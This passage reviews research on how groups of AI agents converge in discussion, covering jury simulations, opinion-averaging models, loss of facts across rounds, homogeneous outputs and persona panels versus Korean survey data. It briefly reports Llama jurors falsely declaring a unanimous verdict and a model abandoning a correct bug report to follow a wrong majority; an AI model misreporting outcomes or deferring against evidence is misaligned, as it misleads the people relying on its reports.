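Most of the increase in agreement occurred without any contact between the models. Seeing the others' verdicts added about six points, and seeing their reasons added about four more. Random verdicts produced slightly less agreement than a second look alone, but about 90% of the models' switches went toward whichever majority those verdicts showed. One model that had correctly spotted a bug dropped its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

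A second look brought roughly 70% of the initially divided panels to agreement in Shu's experiment, compared with about 36% in Batra and colleagues' twelve-round test. Shu's models had only two verdicts to choose from, and most of the code was correct, so models that looked again had an obvious verdict to agree on. Batra and colleagues' questions were more varied and often had more options. How much of a group's agreement comes from discussion therefore depends on the task, and measuring it requires a solo control.

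The reasons had little added effect in Shu's test, but the models saw only short excerpts. Longer arguments might have more effect, as might training models to weigh them. A smaller test on math problems showed the same pattern as the test on code. In one round, unanimity rose from 74% to 97%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

### One dissenter against eleven

Two agents can easily outweigh one, but a lone dissenter with good reasons might still win over a larger group if the agents have time to argue. *12 Angry AI Agents* tests this with the plot of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each agent received the case file with eight items of evidence and a persona based on one of the jurors, including that juror's starting vote. The dissenter's persona included the film's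 strongest arguments, such as that a passing train would have drowned out what a witness claimed to have heard.

The experiment used two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, under three conditions. In the first, the jurors had only their personas. In the second, they were also instructed to weigh all the evidence fairly and update their position if a counterargument was sound. In the third, their personas didn't include a starting vote. Each model was run three times under each condition, for a total of 18 trials. The jurors voted every twelve turns, and a trial ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

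Seventeen of the 18 trials ended in a hung jury. The dissenter kept raising doubts and the others repeated the evidence, but few jurors changed their votes. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per trial under every condition. Llama's jurors changed two votes per trial on average when given only personas, and six when also told to be open-minded.

The only acquittal came from Llama jurors without assigned votes. It took six vote changes, so at least half the jury must have favored acquittal at the first vote. No trial reproduced the film's story of one juror converting the other eleven.

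The dissenter did not give in either, which is surprising given how quickly agents agreed in the other experiments. The most likely reason is the instructions. In the debates on math and code, the program prompted agents to reconsider, and nothing required them to keep their first answer. Here, most jurors were told to hold a particular view, and some had personas that care little about evidence, such as a bigot and a salesman who wants to get to a baseball game. An agent that plays such a juror faithfully should be hard to persuade. Agents with firmly committed personas also kept their positions in the solo runs on electric-car subsidies.

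*12 Angry AI Agents* instead proposes that GPT-4o was more rigid than Llama because it was trained more heavily to be a safe and consistent assistant. The two models differ in many other ways, and three trials per condition are too few to confirm this explanation. Matching the film's outcome is also a demanding standard, because real juries rarely acquit after starting with eleven votes for conviction.

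Some Llama jurors announced that the jury was unanimous when it was not, and wrote stage directions for leaving the room. Anyone who read only the end of those transcripts would have thought the jury had reached a verdict that the jurors' votes did not support.

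## Do agents discussing a contested question meet in the middle?

Questions about abortion or immigration have no agreed correct answer, so researchers cannot score a debate about them by accuracy and instead track where the agents' views end up. An obvious guess is that the agents compromise and settle somewhere near the middle.

### What averaging predicts

The statistician Morris DeGroot put this guess into mathematical form in 1974. In the DeGroot model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces its view with a weighted average of its own view and those of the members it listens to. For example, three agents might start at −0.6, 0 and 0.9 on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for), with each giving half the weight to its own view and a quarter to each of the other two.

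| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The differences shrink to a quarter of their size each round, and the agents converge on 0.1, their starting average. If they all trusted agent C more, they would end closer to 0.9. But an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so the group can never become more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start.

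In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent also gives some weight to its starting view in every update. If that weight is half, the three agents settle at −0.30, 0.04 and 0.56. They no longer reach agreement, but their views stay within the starting range and still average 0.1.

Human groups do not always follow these models either. The Boulder groups became both more united and more liberal, whereas averaging their members' views with equal weights would only have made them more united.

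### Twenty-five personas, together and alone

Fadel and colleagues set up discussions in which averaging the agents' views would lead to a neutral result. They gave 25 agents everyday roles, such as nurse, accountant, factory worker and retiree. For each of four questions, they assigned 12 agents to each side and one to the middle. The questions were whether to protect abortion broadly, whether to put environmental goals before economic growth, whether to increase immigration, and whether a country's politics should move to the left.

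Each discussion had 25 agents, all running on the same small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote two or three sentences, and from the second round on it first read what others had written. Nobody asked the agents to agree. A separate model then rated the stance of each text on a seven-point scale from −1 to +1, without being told which persona had written it.

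The researchers varied who read whom, using three networks. They also gave every discussion a solo control, in which the agents started from the same first-round texts but afterwards reread only their own. This table shows how the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell from its starting average of 0.573:

| What each agent read | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss per run |
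|---|---|---|
| Only its own texts | 0.324 | 44% |
| About six others, mostly its neighbors on a ring | 0.165 | 70% |
| Six or seven others, mostly in its own half of the group | 0.097 | 82% |
| All 24 others | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of the 108 discussions, the group ended with less variety than the same agents did when working alone. Agents working alone also lost variety, but nearly all of that loss came between the first and second rounds, while the groups kept losing variety after the second round. Part of the loss among agents working alone may be a side effect of the instructions, since only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance.

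Most groups did not compromise. In 53 discussions, every agent that still held a view was on the same side (one-sided convergence). In 21 of those, all 25 agents held exactly the same position, always at one end of the scale. In another 36 discussions, the smaller side had shrunk to between one and six agents. Agents became more extreme in groups, where their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but more moderate in solo runs, where it fell to 0.60.

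This looks like the group polarization that psychologists found in people. But the groups in Boulder already leaned liberal, while these agents began evenly divided and had no lean to strengthen. Human groups drawn from two opposite extremes moved toward the center.

The agents' views also converged far more than people's do in deliberative polls, where participants also talk without having to agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the agents' views fell by roughly 0.18 to 0.24, compared with an average of 0.013 in the 21 polls. Some of the difference arises because the researchers deliberately started the agents far apart, and because the standard deviation fell by about 0.09 even among solo agents.

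Fadel and colleagues tested only small models. They also told 13 of the 25 agents to consider themselves prone to confirmation bias, but did not measure the effect of that sentence. The model that scored the texts for stance was imperfect too. It matched one researcher's hand labels exactly for 62% of 1,473 texts and came within one step for 92.5%. Its errors were mostly toward the extremes, so it may have exaggerated how extreme the groups became. These errors probably do not explain the loss of variety, because the agents' self-declared positions showed the same loss in 98 of 108 discussions.

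Where a group ended up also depended on chance. The researchers ran each combination of model, question and network three times with different starting assignments. All three runs reached the same kind of end state in only 8 of 36 combinations.

### Three attempts to preserve disagreement

Fadel and colleagues then changed the instructions and the procedure to see whether the groups could keep more of their variety. They tried three remedies:

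- Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply that nobody else reads, followed by a public one. The program tells the agent how heavily to rely on its own view, from 75% to 95%.
- Role-Grounding Reasoning has each agent begin with an observation from its own role and reason from it. The prompt rules out agreement as a reason.
- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removes names, merges near-duplicate arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides' arguments in opposite orders, and its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction. An agent that has stopped moving also has to answer a devil's advocate.

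| | Final variance | Discussions classed as one-sided | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | 53 of 108 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 46 | 3.9 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 47 | 3.6 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 5 | 4.0 |

All three remedies preserved some variety, but they mostly delayed its loss by about one round. By the tenth round, variance had halved in 84 to 91 of the 108 discussions, depending on the remedy, compared with 105 without any remedy.

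The order-balanced debate reduced one-sided endings more than the other two did, nearly eliminating them. Its groups usually kept a few dissenters and held milder views. However, its rule for accepting changes makes it harder for an agent to change its view at all, even in response to a good argument. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments, so they could not tell whether the agents had become more thoughtful or just less responsive.

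Role-Grounding Reasoning made the agents sound more distinct. A simple text classifier could identify an agent's role from its final message 74% of the time, up from 18%, close to chance. But a nurse and an accountant can give different reasons for the same conclusion, and the groups whose roles became easiest to recognize did not keep noticeably more diverse opinions.

Agents' wording can also converge more than their opinions do. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi (2026) placed a persistently biased minority among neutral agents and found that the agents' wording could become very similar while their measured opinions moved only moderately. Readers may therefore overestimate or underestimate the range of opinion in a transcript if they judge it by how varied the agents sound.

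### Newer models differ from one another

Not all larger models collapse in this way. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had ten agents discuss electric car subsidies for 20 rounds, with five firmly committed personas on each side. Such agents all keep their assigned side when there is no discussion, so any that abandoned it were influenced by the discussion.

| Model | Standard deviation, alone | Standard deviation, after discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
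|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

With two models, all the agents stayed on their original side. With Claude Opus 5, two-fifths of the agents left their side, and half of those joined the other side. Each result comes from only three to five runs, but the differences between models are large enough that a researcher would conclude that agents are stubborn after testing only GPT-4.1, but that they give way after testing only Claude Opus 5.

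With GPT-4.1, the supporters' average rose from 0.67 to 0.91 during the discussion. Arguing with opponents does not seem to have caused the rise, because the table shows that GPT-4.1's agents ended even further apart when they had no opponents to argue with.

Rival groups strengthen polarization among people. To test group loyalty, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues sorted agents with less committed personas into labeled groups according to their starting views. With these labels, GPT-4.1's agents ended with a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.34 after ordinary discussion and 0.60 when the same personas were left alone. The labels seem to have stopped discussion from bringing the agents together, without driving them further apart than they were when left alone. When all the agents started neutral, none of the groups split into camps.

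### Agreement that ignores the starting views

Averaging could fail because agents do not influence one another, or because something else also influences them. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested the DeGroot model of opinion averaging under conditions that should have suited it. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent to give 60% or 80% of the weight to its own view and to divide the rest equally among its neighbors.

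The agents came to agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their views ended at 0.083 on average, and disagreement faded about as fast as the model predicts from the network's connections. But the model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Groups that started out mostly in favor of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted in favor of it.

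The instructions account for some of the agreement. When Yazici and colleagues left the numerical weights out of the prompts, the final standard deviation was twice as large, at 0.165.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked for the missing influence. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fitted several formulas to the results. The most useful addition was a pull toward one position that all the agents share, which corresponds to the model default:

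> next view = *a* × average of own and neighbors' views + *s* × own starting view + *d* × default

The weights *a*, *s* and *d* add up to 1. Predictions of the group's average had up to 88% less error when the default was included. The default received 17% to 37% of the weight and the starting view at most 4%, even though the program kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. Giving extra weight to like-minded neighbors hardly improved the predictions.

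Even a weak pull toward a default answer can determine where a group ends up. Suppose the three agents from the opening example give 90% of the weight to averaging their views and 10% to a default of 0.8. Within a few rounds their views are close together but still well short of 0.8. They then drift toward 0.8 together, and would end there from any starting point. Someone watching would see the agents exchange arguments, reach agreement and grow more confident, even though nothing they said affected where they ended up.

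Probine and colleagues warn that the fitted default may also reflect the prompts and the method that converts text into numbers. The default is useful in a formula, but it does not prove that the model holds a belief.

Averaging can work well when a model has little reason to favor one side of a topic. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence* gives an example.

The experiment, published in full as *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), deliberately used a neutral topic. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models both described DeepSeek V3's agents almost perfectly but fitted Mistral Large's agents much less well.

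### Ending outside the starting range

A default can also move a group beyond every member's starting view. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports this in a task with right answers, in which three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for several diseases, read one other agent's answer and revised its own, for five rounds. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B's agents raised the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting estimate.

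Pokharel and Dantu explain such movements with a hidden anchor, a position that keeps attracting an agent whatever its neighbor says:

> change in view = α × (neighbor's view − own view) + β × (anchor − own view)

If the anchor is the agent's own starting view, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and the group stays within the range of its starting views. An anchor elsewhere can pull the group outside that range. The probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 beyond the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. The anchors pulled all three models' agents about equally strongly, but Llama's anchors were further from its agents' starting views.

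The evidence for the anchor comes mainly from Llama. When Pokharel and Dantu used some runs to predict others, the anchor clearly improved the predictions for Llama, made little difference for Qwen and made them worse for gpt-oss. They also inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than looking for them inside the models.

The neighbors in the tram example also ended up outside their starting range, but by pooling different reasons. The diagnosing agents had all read the same symptoms, so they had no separate evidence to combine. Their extra confidence did not come with better judgment. Llama moved the most and was the least accurate. It settled on the right disease in 43% of runs, while the other two models each did so in 57%.

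### How a slight bias captures a whole group

A strong default is not necessary for a one-sided result. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, shows how a faint preference can become nearly unanimous, using equations that physicists developed for magnets. Agents choose between two options, which count as −1 and +1, and *m* is the group's average choice. In simplified form, the average changes from round to round like this:

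> next *m* = tanh((*c* × *m* + *b*) ÷ *T*)

Here *c* is the pressure to conform, which grows with the number of other agents each one reads, *b* is the individual bias, and *T* is the amount of randomness in the agents' choices. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1. With a slight bias of 0.1 and *T* set to 1, the formula gives these results for a large group that starts without any social influence:

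| Conformity *c* | Agents that end up choosing the favored option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 95% |

In the last row, the first choices split 55 to 45. Agents lean toward the majority they see, and that majority grows each round, to 62%, 72%, 82% and then 89%. The tipping point is where *c* ÷ *T* reaches 1, so reducing the randomness has much the same effect as increasing conformity. Beyond that point, a group that happens to start with a large enough majority for the other option can get stuck on it.

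Okawa tested this with choices that have no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or assigning jobs to Jane or John. The agents saw one another's choices but no reasons. As the formula predicts, weak biases produced near-unanimous groups when randomness was low, and more randomness weakened the effect. The same happened in more practical tasks. Agents building investment portfolios settled on too many American stocks, and GPT-3.5 agents judging models' answers came to favor GPT-3.5's. At low randomness, settling took only one or two rounds.

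Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents weakened the one-sided agreement but did not eliminate it. In the test with Jane and John, DeepSeek conformed most, while the GPT models showed little sign of conforming.

People conform too, but *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that agents followed their peers more closely than people did when revising their answers in a card-selection task. Conformity can also move agents further than it moves people in Sunstein's account, where people who only conform stop at the group's average. Okawa's agents can't settle on an average because they have only two options, so following the majority takes the whole group to one end. Fadel and colleagues' agents could choose among seven positions, including neutral, so bias and conformity could explain why so many of those groups ended on one side, but not why they went to the far end of it.

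### Do human explanations of polarization work for agents?

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) recreates the kind of experiment in which Moscovici and Zavalloni first reported group polarization. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group leaned in favor, with an average of 1.5. They discussed the question until they agreed, then each gave a private rating. A human group with this lean would be expected to move toward 3.

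This time the agents did meet in the middle of their starting views. Across 24 runs with three models, their average view moved by only −0.09, and it ended between 1 and 2 in 21 of those runs.

Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to every agent's profile to represent one possible cause of polarization, and compared the results with matching runs without it:

| Sentence about | Expected effect on the shift | Measured effect |
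|---|---|---|
| Being open to arguments one has not heard before | More polarization | +0.19, possibly chance |
| Preferring to say what one really thinks | More polarization | +0.09, possibly chance |
| The question being one of fact | More polarization | −0.03, possibly chance |
| Caring about the question | More polarization | −0.08, possibly chance |
| Not wanting to hold the group up | Less polarization | −0.23 |

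Only the pressure to conform had a clear effect, and it moved the group away from the extreme. Telling agents to say what they really thought increased speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per discussion, but their ratings hardly changed.

But this is weak evidence against the persuasive-arguments explanation, because a sentence that makes agents receptive to new arguments does not give them any new arguments. A fairer test would give each agent its own set of reasons and vary how many favored each side. The ordinary discussions were also very short, at 2.5 turns for four agents, so some agents may have said nothing before the group agreed.

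The requirement to agree probably helps explain why these agents compromised when Fadel and colleagues' did not. Four agents with ratings from 0 to 3 can quickly settle on a number in between. The 25 personas did not have to agree and kept responding to one another for ten rounds, giving a majority much more time to grow or a default to take hold. The two experiments also used different models, so the rules of the discussion may not explain the whole difference.

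## Which facts and reasons are lost as agents converge?

Measures of opinion show agents' final positions but not which facts and reasons they still mention, so researchers track individual facts through the discussion.

### Counting facts round by round

Wan and colleagues call their procedure for measuring factual attrition DelibTrace. In full, it has six steps:

1. GPT-5 breaks the background of an issue into single checkable statements, called atomic facts, and merges those that overlap.
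2. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or answers the question.
3. GPT-5 sorts the facts into four partial accounts, like those of people who each know part of a story. Every fact appears in at least one account, and no account contains them all.
4. Each agent receives one account and a starting answer, yes or no, and writes a post that mentions all its facts.
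5. For three rounds, the agents read other agents' latest posts and rewrite their own as a single paragraph. The instructions ask them to keep their facts and details as far as possible.
6. After each round, GPT-5 checks which facts the posts still contain.

The researchers used 710 ethical cases and 1,044 news cases. The ethical cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose ones that had divided readers. The news cases paired an article with a yes-or-no question likely to be controversial. On average, an ethical case had about 12 facts and a news case about 16, with about eight critical facts in each.

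As in a hidden profile, each participant starts with only some of the facts. But these agents state nearly all of them in their first posts, so any later loss happens after the facts have come out. This table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when all the agents read one another:

| | Ethics, after one round | Ethics, after three | News, after one round | News, after three |
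|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 78% | 92% | 72% |

GPT-4.1's loss on news rose to about 72% when agents could read only their neighbors in a chain or a tree. The other two models lost between 22% and 38%, depending on the cases and the network.

Repeated rewriting can lose facts even without discussion, so the researchers ran a control on the news cases in which GPT-4.1 agents revised only their own posts. These agents lost 19% of the critical facts in three rounds, compared with 68% in discussion, so most of the loss came from reading and answering others. GPT-4.1 may also have lost more than the other models because it writes more briefly. When asked for short descriptions of 100 news articles, it averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

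### How the details disappear

In the discussion of universal basic income described in the opening section, the agents drifted from concrete evidence to general claims and reached a conclusion that Wan and colleagues consider biased.

Another case shows the process post by post. A woman has booked a holiday abroad with her boyfriend for about $1,000 each. His passport expired in May 2018, and she has reminded him several times to renew it. The deadline is close, and she plans to stop reminding him and travel alone if he misses it. The question is whether she is wrong.

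One agent's first post answered yes and gave six facts, including the year-long relationship, the date the passport expired, the reminders and the arguments. After one round, the agent still mentioned the expired passport and the cost of the trip, but not the date. By the second round, it had dropped the passport too and was writing about "balancing" support with accountability. In its last post, it decided that her choice "isn't wrong", though it would have preferred one final warning. Someone who read only that post would not know what the boyfriend had failed to do. Across the whole group, 40% of the facts remained.

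Wan and colleagues suspect that the agent changed its mind because the facts had faded. The posts also support a simpler explanation, which is that the other agents persuaded it. They argued that repeated reminders were turning the woman into a caretaker, a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on when a passport expired. The agent may have been right to change its answer, even though its post became much less informative.

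### What the count can and cannot establish

An agent can leave a fact out of its post because nobody disputes it, or because the agent has already taken it into account. People also stop repeating facts that they still remember. But each new prompt for these agents contains the question, the agent's own last post and the last posts of the agents it reads, without the original facts. If none of those posts mentions a fact, the agent can no longer use it. A program that supplied the original facts again in every round might lose far fewer of them.

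The results for individual agents look even worse, with losses of 61 to 85 percentage points for critical facts, but the formula exaggerates them:

> retention = facts both assigned and mentioned ÷ facts either assigned or mentioned

The agent in the passport case ended with two of its six original facts and one it had learned from others. It kept a third of its own facts, but its score is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%, because the learned fact is added to the denominator. An agent that kept all six and learned six more would score only 50%. Learning facts from other agents does not lower the group figures in the table, because every fact on the list belonged to some agent at the start.

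The label "critical" is also uncertain. Three people judged which fact in a pair was critical. They matched GPT-5's label 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and agreed only moderately with one another. They did better at recognizing which facts a post mentioned, matching the expected answer 90% of the time. The main result does not depend on the label, because less important facts disappeared even faster. Only 20% of all the facts remained after GPT-4.1's news discussions.

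### Whether the loss does harm

Any summary leaves things out, and some of that loss is harmless. The loss becomes a problem when the remaining facts give a false picture. Suppose a report estimates that a tram line will halve traffic noise, but only if the city also bans trucks. If the group repeats the estimate without the condition, what it says is true but misleading.

Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the group's surviving facts with the full list and judge whether they would seriously mislead a reader. It judged them misleading in 31% of ethical cases and 34% of news cases after one round, and in 65% and 58% after three. The number of surviving facts only partly explained the result (the correlations were −0.26 and −0.31), so it also matters which facts disappear. The surviving facts tended to be more general, scoring 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstraction, compared with 2.33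 for the lost facts.

The researchers also tested moral judgments on cases where human readers nearly all agreed and a single model gave the right answer from the full story. After discussion, a majority of agents gave the wrong answer in 19% of these cases. But the test could only reveal harm, because the single model had already answered every case correctly. The agents also started with partial stories and assigned answers, so the loss of facts may not have caused all the errors. A fairer test would compare these discussions with ones in which the agents had the facts in front of them throughout.

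Another test checked whether groups return to the model's default answer. The majority's final answer matched the answer the same model gave directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and network. Random choices between two answers would match half the time, so this is a real but moderate tendency. It is weak evidence for a default, however, because the model answering directly had read the full background, and it may have agreed with the group because the facts favored that answer. The experiments on networks of agents in the previous section give better evidence because they compared groups with different starting views.

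Missing facts can also leave a group unable to reject a false claim. In another experiment, one agent received a stance opposed to everyone else's and a false claim about a news story. The claim appeared in 59% of the final group outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognized every such claim as false when it had the whole article. Only 13% of the false claims that entered early were gone by the end.

### Keeping disagreement does not keep the facts

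Agents that keep their positions may still lose the evidence for them. When Wan and colleagues told some agents to be stubborn and others to be open-minded, the stubborn agents kept much more of their disagreement but hardly more of their facts. A group can therefore keep disagreeing and still become bland if each side only repeats a general claim.

Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts in news cases, while groups of three GPT versions kept 36%. Most of this difference may come from including two models that write at greater length, rather than from mixing models, because the same three models averaged 56% when each worked only with copies of itself.

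The format of the discussion matters as well. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, followed single claims through discussions of 40 short news cases among five agents. They tried free discussion and four methods designed for human groups. In three of these, including the nominal group technique, agents repeatedly read everyone's pooled contributions. In the fourth, brainwriting, contributions pass from one agent to the next. The researchers ran each method with all its rules and again with only its core structure:

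| Format | Agreement on specific claims (0–1) | Distinct claims | Original report kept (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 | 0.71 |
| Nominal group technique, core only | 0.52 | 10.4 | 0.77 |
| Nominal group technique, all rules | 0.32 | 13.2 | 0.51 |
| Brainwriting, core only | 0.30 | 14.3 | 0.75 |
| Brainwriting, all rules | 0.17 | 18.2 | 0.69 |

Pooling produced more agreement and a narrower range of claims than passing contributions along. In all four methods, though, removing the extra rules raised both agreement and the share of the original report that agents still conveyed. Jiang, Peng and colleagues suggest that new details and contrasting views take up limited space that agents could otherwise use for what they already know, so a rule meant to make a discussion richer can push out the original facts.

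This qualifies Wan and colleagues' account without contradicting it, since facts faded here too. In the pooled methods with all their rules, the share of the original report that agents conveyed fell by 35% from the first stage to the fourth, compared with 11% in brainwriting. Some omitted facts came back when other agents repeated them, but the average recovery was only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. The agents were also asked to suggest causes, consequences and policies, so around nine-tenths of their claims went beyond the report. Those additions make a discussion more varied, but nobody checked whether they were true.

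### Sameness before anyone speaks

In their experiment, Wan and colleagues gave each agent different facts. Many AI panels aren't given different facts, so their reasons have to come from the models themselves. If the models all produce much the same material, a discussion can be bland from the first message.

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests, based on real users' chatbot queries, and had each model answer every request 50 times. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning and wording, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. For 79% of the model-request combinations, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth,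 two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine words.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these score about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. The original answers were therefore more similar than answers with different ideas, but by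 much less than the first comparison suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the most famous example from the study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, which had described metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, 90% of the original answers mentioned a river and only 3% involved weaving. The answers were therefore even more concentrated than two clusters, although there was a long tail of rare metaphors. Rivers are also among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a comparison with people is essential.

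Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supply one. They used 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered, and gave them to 23 open models:

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.86 |
| Different models | 0.75 |
| Different people | 0.66 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and there the gap is 0.09. It appeared in all 13 languages except Basque. Models wrote answers about four times as long as people did, which could affect the scores. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and different people, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat that check for different models. The human figure is also rough because there were only about three human answers per request. In the table, switching models adds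 more variety than asking one model again, which is a practical reason to use several models in a panel.

When answers are single words, agreement can be counted directly, without similarity scores. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models, including recent ones from the largest companies, responded to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the responses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

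Models that avoided the most common answer often chose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Answers in some categories were more varied, and honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23% of answers. None of these tests asked for arguments about a contested policy, and a model that nearly always names an oak may still produce many reasons for and against a tram line. But Flechtner's agents without personas also began with far less varied views than citizens' assemblies did, so the problem is not limited to tests like these.

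### Where the sameness comes from

Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured how similar answers were after successive stages of this further training. Answers were already very similar once the models had learned to follow instructions, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

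To test whether instruction training creates a model's favorite metaphors or only brings them out, Fortier and colleagues trained a Llama model on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they later tested. The model still developed a favorite metaphor for four of the five. They then added one example for each topic. When the example matched the model's existing favorite, that favorite rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river, and it adopted the sandwich comparison only after they had included five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preferences mostly come from the first stage of training, which would make them hard to remove later by adding a few varied examples.

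Prompts can still shift a model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests in five ways, for instance by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be due to chance, and they could classify fewer of the answers. A different role can make a model less likely to give its most common answer, but the experiment did not show that it widens the range of ideas.

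## Can a panel of AI personas stand in for a real public?

A panel of personas can be balanced only if its members hold the views of the people they represent. Jang, Min and colleagues set two conditions for a simulated public in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). Before discussion, the agents' opinions should have the same distribution as the population's. During discussion, what the other agents write should influence each agent's conclusions. The researchers, from KAIST and Seoul National University in South Korea, tested whether agents met both conditions, then re-ran a real deliberative poll with simulated participants.

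### Answers to a national survey

The first test used 640 personas based on Korean census data, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age, education and region. Each persona also had a short life story. It chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys. This table shows the share choosing the first position when the personas ran on GPT-6-sol, the study's main model:

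| First position | Personas | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Use stronger environmental penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Prepare for floods and heat waves before expanding renewables | 97% | 70% |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
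| Expand childcare support before improving the curriculum | 79% | 58% |
| Help families with tax breaks before cash | 11% | 56% |
| Ease income limits on housing loans before giving young families priority for new homes | 98% | 53% |

The average gap was 31 percentage points. It ranged from 23 to 31 points across the six models, and was 33 points for American personas answering American survey questions. Most of the Korean questions originally had more than two options, but giving the personas the original questionnaires did not reduce the gap.

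Describing a person to the model helped only a little. The gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 when the life story was added.

The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons of demographic groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, which is no better than chance. For example, 53% of Koreans aged 60 and over supported stronger environmental penalties, compared with 49% of those under 30. Among the personas, 32% of the older group supported them, compared with 39% of the younger group.

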